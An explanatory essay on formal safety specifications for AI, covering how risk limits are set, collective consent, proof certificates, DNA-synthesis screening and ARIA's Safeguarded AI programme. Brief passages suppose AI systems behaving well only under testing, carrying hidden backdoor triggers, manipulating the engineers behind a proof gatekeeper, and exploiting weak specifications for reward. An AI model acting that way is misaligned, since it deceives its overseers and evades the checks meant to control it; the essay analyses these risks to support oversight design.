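An AI auditor's warning is easier to check than its approval. If the auditor reports a fault in the painkiller rule, it can give an example, such as two tablets at 8:00. A simple program can confirm that the example satisfies the formula, and a nurse can confirm that it is dangerous, so nobody has to take the auditor's word for it. If the auditor reports no faults, there is no example to check, and people who are already too ready to approve specifications may stop looking for faults.

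The hospital could estimate how reliable the auditor's approval is by planting errors in some formulas and counting how many the auditor finds. But the result would apply only to errors similar to the planted ones, and the hospital's staff can't plant a misunderstanding that they share with the auditor.

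## Who decides how much risk a specification allows?

The hospital robot's specification allows a one-in-a-million chance that it hits someone in a year. A verifier can establish whether the robot stays within that limit, but no calculation can show that the limit is right. A stricter limit would slow the robot and delay medicines, while a looser one would put people in the corridor at more risk. Patients waiting for medicines and visitors walking to the lifts may disagree about where to set the limit.

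Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the numerical limits on risk, ideally by collective deliberation. One form they mention is a societal risk curve, which sets how often accidents of each size may happen. Ammann also treats acceptable risk as a choice, and wants specifications to come close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection.

### Limits in other industries

Aviation authorities derived their best-known limit from accident records. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the reasoning in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes:

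1. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes used to happen about once per million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. A new design should do no worse, which means at most one such accident per ten million hours.
3. The authorities assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. Each may therefore happen at most once per billion flight hours.

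Accident records supplied the starting point, but requiring new aircraft to be no worse than old ones was a judgement, and the figure of 100 was a convenient guess.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits on each person's annual risk of death. In "Reducing Risks, Protecting People" (2001), it gives these guidelines:

| Annual risk of death | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Over 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Normally unacceptable |
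| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Under 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

These figures go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The HSE published them for comment in 1988 and revised them in 1992. It based the limit for workers on the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations. The limit for the public is ten times stricter, since people who live near a plant haven't chosen its risks.

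Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between 100 accidents that each kill one person and one accident that kills 100. Regulators use F-N curves to make this distinction. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve gives the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. In 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer introduced a forerunner that plotted the frequency of radioactive releases from nuclear reactors against their size.

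The HSE gives a single point on such a curve. For one industrial site, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this on the risks that society had tolerated around the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites gives a whole line:

*F*(*N*) ≤ 10⁻³ / *N*² per year

For an accident with 50 deaths, the Dutch formula allows a chance of 4 in 10 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. The two limits differ somewhat in purpose, because the HSE expects operators to do better than its limit wherever practicable. But two neighbouring countries with similar industries chose very different numbers. Squaring the number of deaths in the Dutch formula is also a choice. It requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer, so it treats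 one large accident as worse than several small ones with the same total deaths.

### What carries over to AI

The hospital could use aviation's method and require the robot to injure no more people than the porters' trolleys did. This works only where an AI system replaces something with a known safety record, so it doesn't help with a new kind of system.

Numerical risk limits are hard to transfer because they depend on their units. For a robot that runs day and night, the aviation limit of one failure per billion hours is looser than a limit of one in a million per year, though it sounds far stricter. The robot works 8,760 hours a year, so the aviation limit would allow it almost nine failures of a single type per million years.

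Aviation authorities require manufacturers to follow a disciplined process when developing software, and the process is stricter for more critical software. They don't ask for an estimate of how often programming errors will make the software fail. A manufacturer whose robot runs on a neural network therefore can't simply copy the accepted ways of showing that an aircraft meets its numerical limits.

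F-N curves are useful for AI because many copies of a system can fail together. Suppose 10,000 hospital robots each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of injuring someone. If they fail independently, one injury will occur about every 100 years. If the only danger is a faulty update that they all share, 10,000 injuries will occur at once about every million years. The risk per robot and the average number of injuries are the same in both cases, so only a limit on large accidents distinguishes between them.

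It also matters whether people have chosen the risk. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Starr's view that accepting a risk is inseparable from how people perceive it. It argues that society has not accepted a risk tolerance for AI, and that this lets developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify.

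Developers have mostly set their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 10% for consulting the public or regulators because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what risks they would accept. Wider consultations have tended to involve specialists. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two workshops with people from universities, industry, civil society and government.

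### Combining different tolerances

Even if the hospital asks everyone, it still has to turn their answers into one number. Suppose patients accept an annual risk of 1 in a million, nurses 1 in 100,000 and managers 1 in 1,000. The result depends heavily on the rule for combining them. The last column shows what happens if the managers exaggerate and claim to accept 1 in 100:

| Rule | Limit | Limit if the managers exaggerate |
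|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude | About 1 in 46,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Ordinary mean | About 1 in 3,000 | About 1 in 300 |

The ordinary mean is about 340 times looser than the strictest answer, and the managers' answer largely determines it. If the strictest answer set the limit, the managers couldn't loosen it by exaggerating, but the patients could tighten it to 1 in a billion by claiming to accept no more than that. The median is resistant to exaggeration in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that no group can gain by misreporting under the median, provided each group always prefers a limit closer to its own ideal.

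However, the median doesn't account for who bears the risk. If the robot endangers only patients, it isn't obvious why a manager's tolerance should count at all. Weighting the groups by size could also change the result, since the median would be 1 in 1,000 if managers were a majority. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should also set such weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who defined a safety constraint and whether it suppresses the views of some populations more than others.

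Even if the hospital gives the robot several specifications, as the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI allows, it still has to decide how much risk to accept. If the robot must satisfy all of the patients', nurses' and managers' specifications, the hospital has adopted the strictest rule.

Sometimes a system can satisfy everyone by spreading the risk. Suppose two wards each accept an annual risk of up to 1 in 100,000, and the robot's route can pass either one. Always passing the same ward would expose it to a risk of 1.6 in 100,000, which is above its limit. If the robot chooses between them at random each day, each ward faces 0.8 in 100,000, which both accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how many questions it takes to find such a solution when nobody knows people's limits in advance. It leaves aside the possibility that people misstate their limits.

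### Research on collective consent

In October 2024 the ARIA programme that Ammann now directs offered £3.4 million for research on questions like these. It asked for ways to help people deliberate about specifications, draw up societal risk curves, and bargain when their risk tolerances can't be reconciled. Of the six teams it chose, two work directly on how people should set a specification. The other four study law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, and private verification.

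One of the two teams has published a theory of collective consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should regard as acceptable, given each person's ranking of the options and which ones that person accepts. The answer may be all, some or none of them. They would exclude an option because too few people accept it, because it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or because a decisively better option exists.

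A majority vote deals only with the lack of support. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues let a group block an option that all its members reject if:

|*S*| / *a* > 1 − *b*

Here |*S*| is the size of the group, *a* is the number of people who accept the option, and *b* is the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it. Suppose the hospital is considering ten ways to run the robot. Of 100 patients, 75 accept all ten, and the other 25, who use wheelchairs, reject all ten and rank them in the same order. A majority vote would allow all ten. Under this rule, the left side is 25/75, or about 0.33, so the wheelchair users can block the three options they rank lowest, for which 1 − *b* is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If more people reject an option than accept it, the left side exceeds 1 and they can always block it.

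A simpler version of the rule divides by the total number of people instead of *a*. Dong and colleagues show that this version corresponds to a game in which everyone has an equal budget to spend on excluding options.

They tested the rules on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI-written answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. For 50 prompts, a majority vote allowed at least one answer that a minority could have blocked even under the simpler version. For 52 prompts, the simpler version allowed answers that fewer than half the people accepted. The rule with *a* avoided both problems.

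The third reason for excluding an option under Dong and colleagues' principle is that someone rejects it while everyone accepts another. In the hospital's case, this oddly produces the strictest risk limit again, because the patients, nurses and managers all accept a risk of 1 in a million. The result would change only if somebody rejected that limit, for instance because it would make the robot too slow to deliver medicines. The hospital therefore has to ask people about the effects of each limit as well as the risk.

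The theory assumes that people answer truthfully, and none of the datasets involved people choosing a probability for a formal specification. The other team, at the AI & Democracy Foundation, is designing deliberative processes for writing formal safety specifications. Its project page reports no results.

### When the public sets the rules

Members of the public have helped write rules for AI systems, but mostly in ordinary language. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, cite Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for the Anthropic project, and the company trained a model on the result.

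OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries for "Collective Alignment" (2025). It compared their judgements of AI answers with its Model Spec, found that the two mostly agreed, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI decided which disagreements justified a change, so the participants only advised the company.

*Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, by Pop Stefanija and Heyman, describes an exercise closer to a safety specification. A representative sample of Brussels residents served on a citizens' jury about an imaginary AI system that shares out electricity during a shortage. FARI's *A citizen jury for socially acceptable AI systems*, an interview about the project, gives the Dutch child benefits scandal as a warning. An algorithm had helped decide which claims were suspicious, and the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud. The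 jury project's researchers wanted residents to confront the conflicts of values in the electricity system's design, such as whose power should go off first.

A jury's conclusions may be hard to turn into a formula. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes that participants judge an AI system's effects on a scale from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables" people's freedom, and record their arguments. It deliberately avoids quantification. If a jury concludes that hospitals should come before offices "except in unusual cases", an engineer still has to define the unusual cases and choose an acceptable probability that the system gets them wrong.

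*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, suggests that assemblies develop norms about safety and responsibility but not diagnose technical incidents, because they are too slow and lack the specialised knowledge. For the robot, an assembly could choose the risk limit and leave the proof to engineers. It would also need a say in the definitions, because they affect what the limit allows. For example, if "hit" excludes a glancing blow to a wheelchair, the robot could graze wheelchairs every week and still meet the one-in-a-million limit.

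### Does formal language help democratic control?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can inspect and debate a concrete statement. They note that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind a claim to meet a risk limit, and regulators and the public can challenge them. A patients' group could object to how the robot's specification defines "hit", or show that the world model contains no wheelchairs. If the robot had learned from thousands of human ratings instead, the group would have no written definition to challenge.

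Few patients can read a temporal formula, and even researchers who had used such formulas often mistranslated them in tests. Formal language can also make a moral decision look like a technical one. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites earlier findings that formal definitions of fairness conflict and that choosing between them takes moral deliberation. People who don't know that other definitions exist can't ask for one.

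Bachmann and colleagues accept that many of the people an AI system affects won't be experts. They suggest deliberation to help people form their views, or intermediaries with technical knowledge, such as regulators and advocacy groups. In aviation, for example, passengers rely on agencies to read certification documents. Examples would also help, because few people can say whether they prefer 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, but they can compare one injury every ten years across a country's 10,000 robots with one every 100 years.

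With intermediaries, the case for formal specifications is fairly strong, provided the developer publishes the specification and the world model. A company that keeps them secret is no easier to oversee than one with a secret training process. People also need the power to change what they find. For Bachmann and colleagues, the first collective decision is whether to build the system at all, before any specification exists. If the hospital asks patients only which risk limit the robot should meet, they cannot say they would rather keep the porters.

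## Could formal specifications make a very capable AI safe?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to build it so that it provably satisfies requirements that people have specified. AGI here means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The paper also argues that building AGI this way will soon be technically feasible.

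Both men also co-wrote the more cautious *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which Dalrymple and colleagues describe a portfolio of research that could plausibly produce strong guarantees. They say that once an AI system is dangerous enough, its developers should have to show that it is safe.

### The case for proofs

One argument for formal specifications is that tests can't rule out rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The result also stops applying if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more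 aggressive once they are used to these cars.

Tests are even less reliable for a system that can recognise them, because it may behave well only while someone is testing it. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A proof covers every input that the world model allows, including ones that no tester would try. The online essay *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that proofs may therefore be the best protection against superintelligent systems, whose plans people couldn't foresee. But a proof of safety requires people to first write down what they want to protect.

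Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory. This is good evidence for using models as well as trial and error. However, everyone agrees that a collapsed bridge has failed, while there is no such agreement about most of the harm an AI system could do.

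The second argument is that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. For example, a robot approaches a person who is standing still. Let *v* be its speed, *b* its braking power and *d* the distance to the person, and define:

*B* = *v*²/2*b* − *d*

This is the braking distance minus the available distance. The robot never hits the person while moving if three conditions hold:

- *B* is at most zero at the start.
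- *B* is above zero whenever the robot is touching the person and still moving.
- The controller never takes the robot from a state where *B* is at most zero to one where it is above zero.

A function like *B* is called a certificate. For a complicated machine, an AI system might take a long time to find one, but a much simpler program could check that it meets the conditions. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to store and check such certificates for systems with neural networks, so that AI does the searching and people have to trust only a small checker.

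The third argument is that AI can supply the labour. In reply to a critic in 2024, Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and said he expected this to "open the floodgates". The forecast has held up well, since AI systems have now proved famous conjectures and verified parts of more than a hundred software libraries. Metz reports that experts need years to verify an application by hand, while start-ups are building AI systems that could do it in hours or days. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream within a year. But he says that hearing someone has verified a system doesn't make him confident it is correct, because verified systems can still have bugs.

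### A DNA synthesiser that cannot make a pathogen

Proponents and critics disagree sharply about the example of a DNA synthesiser. Customers order DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine assembles it. The manufacturer wants a proof that the machine can never make a dangerous pathogen.

One specification uses a list of banned sequences. Let *L* be the set of all 50-letter stretches that occur in them. For every order *x*:

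made(*x*) → no 50-letter stretch of *x* is in *L*

To prove this, the verifier has to show that the comparison program works, that the machine makes only what the program has approved, and that nobody can change the list without permission. None of this requires a model of disease. If nobody tampers with the machine, the guarantee holds for every customer, including an AI system much cleverer than the engineers. Most false alarms would come from harmless organisms that share genes with dangerous ones. Coincidences would be rare, because two random stretches of 50 letters match with a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

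But different DNA can have the same effect. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and several different groups can encode the same building block of a protein, as is the case for most of these building blocks. Engineers can allow for this by comparing the proteins that the DNA encodes. A harder problem is that a protein may still work after some of its building blocks change, and there is no simple rule for telling which changes will leave it working.

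Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested this in "Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools" (2025). They used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, and found that the software DNA companies use to screen orders didn't reliably detect the new versions. They then helped update the software, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work. They had to predict which versions those were, so a specification that covers redesigned proteins contains a predicate that nobody can define exactly.

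The other specification states what people want. For every order *x*, every person *h* and every way *u* of using the DNA:

made(*x*) → P(*h* becomes ill | *x*, *u*) ≤ ε

A verifier now needs a model of which molecules the DNA produces, which cells they affect, how the immune system responds and whether the result spreads. The harm also depends on the person, because a bacterium that is harmless to most people can kill a patient without a working immune system. If ε is very small, hardly anything passes verification.

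Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, criticises a proposal of this kind in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what all human DNA does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. The thousand years is rhetorical, but current models of cells do fall far short of what the proof would need. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first computer model of a whole cell, a bacterium with only 525 genes, and it was an approximation. A proof about human disease would have to cover many kinds of human cell, each with about 20,000 genes, and every organism someone might make.

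A manufacturer could avoid modelling disease by using a conservative predicate. The machine would make only sequences from a list of known harmless ones and send every other order to an expert. The verifier could prove that the machine follows this rule. But many researchers order new sequences, so experts would have to review many orders, and the proof would not cover their judgements.

The critics are therefore right that a proof can't guarantee that an order "cannot cause disease", although it can stop customers from ordering anything on the list, as the proponents claim. This limit matters most if the customer is a very capable AI system that wants to cause harm, because it would look for a pathogen that isn't on the list.

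### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson made the general form of this objection in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would also need accurate data about starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson says engineers have understood such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them. He adds that nobody has produced the kind of proof these advocates promise, even for today's drones.

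Ammann replied to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others in "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI" (2025). She mainly argues that the approach promises guarantees only relative to a world model, which can include its own uncertainty. Whether anyone can build a model good enough to make such a guarantee useful depends on the application. This is possible for a robot's brakes but not yet for human disease.

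Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems that people can verify. Critics often cite the halting problem, the proven fact that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro said this was irrelevant because engineers only have to verify the programs they design to be verifiable, not every possible program. He also limited the proof to showing that adversaries in a specified class can't violate specified criteria, such as by obtaining a cryptographic key.

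This reply works well for software and hardware but less well for the rest of the world, because nobody designed the human body or the stock market to be easy to verify. One commenter on Dickson's essay, who strongly supports writing software that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

Because Omohundro's idea relies on a specified class of adversaries, it also matters who specifies that class. Suppose engineers prove that a lock resists everyone who lacks the key and can't open the casing. The proof doesn't cover someone who persuades the guard to hand over the key. Omohundro wants social mechanisms to resist manipulation too, but a specification for that has to define manipulation. A very capable AI system might well be better at persuasion than at breaking locks.

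### Proofs about neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights, or internal numbers, of a large neural network are too complex to analyse. Omohundro replies that researchers have done a fair amount of work on verifying neural networks. That work is not yet sufficient, since even the largest network in the 2026 verification contest was tiny compared with a large language model. The contest also didn't test whether a large language model would ever deceive its users, and nobody has a formula for that.

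Tegmark and Omohundro suggest avoiding the problem by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, to work out what the network has learned. An AI system could then rewrite this as an ordinary program, which is easier to verify. This might work for a skill with a compact description, such as sorting a list, but is less likely to work for recognising a frightened patient, which may have no short description.

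Another approach is to leave the neural network unverified and check what it produces. Suppose a very capable AI system designs a controller for a power grid. A separate program, the gatekeeper, releases the controller only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. If the specification and the grid model are right, the gatekeeper will reject any dangerous controller. If the controller is also the AI system's only output, nobody has to understand the system, and its motives don't matter.

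The last condition is easy to overlook. The system's explanations of its design can influence the engineers who read them, and no proof about the grid covers that influence. The gatekeeper therefore also needs rules about what else the AI system may communicate. Engineers can write down a rule such as "nothing leaves this computer except the controller and its proof", because it is about outputs.

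### Narrow systems and general ones

The gatekeeper lets people use a general AI system safely for narrow tasks. The grid controller has one job, a few measurements and a known set of failures, whereas a general assistant may give medical advice and negotiate contracts. To put a gatekeeper between the assistant and its users, engineers would need a specification for every task, or one that covers them all.

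Developers might also have little reason to accept such a limit. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for AI safety work. He thinks a proposal to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that systems with safety guarantees can remain competitive. That seems plausible for power grids, where customers already pay for assurance and regulators can demand it. It is much less plausible for general assistants, since a company that skips the proofs can sell its product sooner.

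Several papers claim there are mathematical limits too. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. By these definitions, no system can be all three.

Such a conflict can arise when a program asks the AI system, "Will this program run forever?" The program stops if the system answers "yes" and runs forever if it answers "no" or stays silent. Either answer would be false, so a safe system has to stay silent. A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly answer "yes", so the system has failed to match human ability.

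The theorem shows that a safe and trusted system can't match people on every question. It doesn't show that such a system has to be dangerous or even much less useful, because a system can stay silent about one strange program without hurting anyone.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes another limit. Any fixed, sound verification system can handle only a certain amount of information, however fast the computer, and some cases contain more. An AI could therefore be safe even though no proof of its safety exists. Omohundro's answer to the halting problem applies here too, since a gatekeeper can reject any design that lacks a proof. This may rule out some safe designs, and nobody knows whether these would include the most capable.

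Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proves that when a system checks the meaning of its own output, even simplified versions of the task are NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking whether a neural network has a given property is also NP-complete in general, and current tools still answer most of the contest's questions. Young also uses information theory to argue that the specification itself has limits. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a faster verifier can't supply information about what people want that the specification leaves out.

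So the objections to proof matter least for narrow systems, where engineers can choose a design they know how to verify, and AI is making verification easier. The objections to specification get stronger as a system becomes more general, because a specification for a grid controller has to define a blackout, while one for a general assistant has to define harm. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that provable safety is the only path to safe AGI depends on defining harm formally, and easier proofs don't solve that problem.

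### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was supposed to be the largest test of these ideas. According to Ammann's summary, its original thesis in early 2024 was that the programme would show that frontier AI, the most advanced systems available, could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

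The programme began in mid-2024. In November 2025 it cancelled one of its main parts, a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team.

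ARIA instead broadened the scope of its tools, which had been aimed at controlling physical machines, to include software, hardware, groups of AI agents and more informal knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send signals that once travelled along dedicated wires. Dalrymple worked on information technology because results come faster there, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly, and because AI systems that carry out long research tasks will need better human oversight.

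Under Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the programme moves £18 million from training AI models to the tools. According to the thesis, timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American defence programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

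One of the new projects, Keystone, involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Lausanne. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Keystone aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. The same chip may process several customers' requests, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or shut the service down. In its call for such projects, ARIA says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a machine checks the proofs.

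None of this shows that safety specifications failed. Dalrymple and Ammann give other reasons for the changes, namely the speed of AI progress and the politics of getting countries to agree. Nor does it show that specifications work for very capable AI, because ARIA dropped the planned team before it could try. The new applications also avoid the hardest part. The firewall's main rule could be:

for every message *m*: passes(*m*) → an authorised sender signed *m*

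Without defining harm, engineers can write a specification that requires a valid key for every order. It would keep out an attacker without one, but it would still allow an authorised engineer's order to open the wrong valve.

ARIA also hopes that AI companies will train their models with its tools, because a proof has to cover every case and is therefore much harder to fake than a set of passed tests. This advantage depends on the specification being right. As the faulty reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark showed, an AI system can write a valid proof that a program meets a wrong specification. A model trained with these tools would learn to write better proofs, but it might also learn to exploit weak specifications if its trainers rewarded it for proving that programs meet them.

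Other supporters have moved in the same direction. In late 2025, a newsletter about Guaranteed Safe AI announced in *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2025) that it would focus more directly on AI security.

### What specialists recommend

Surveys of specialists are mostly about this more modest use of proofs. In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods researchers. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page where the public can vote on statements about the work, describes the survey's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. A researcher could answer yes and still think that nobody will ever write a specification for a general assistant.

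*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proofs can eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, so developers don't have to fix those faults one at a time, and that AI-written code could make this practical at scale. But it also says that proofs can't remove every risk.

An earlier survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), asked specialists to rate research on AI reliability and security. It scored each area by multiplying its importance by its tractability, with a maximum of 25. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 and testing AI systems for hacking ability scored 19.1. Six of the ten most promising approaches aimed to improve tests for dangerous abilities, and the specialists generally preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theoretical work. Because tractability counts towards the score, work that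 people already know how to do tends to rank higher, and theory could rank low even if specialists think it important. The specialists also answered before AI made proofs much easier to produce. That change could raise their view of how tractable verification is, but it would give them less reason to change their minds about how hard it is to say what a general system should be proved to do.
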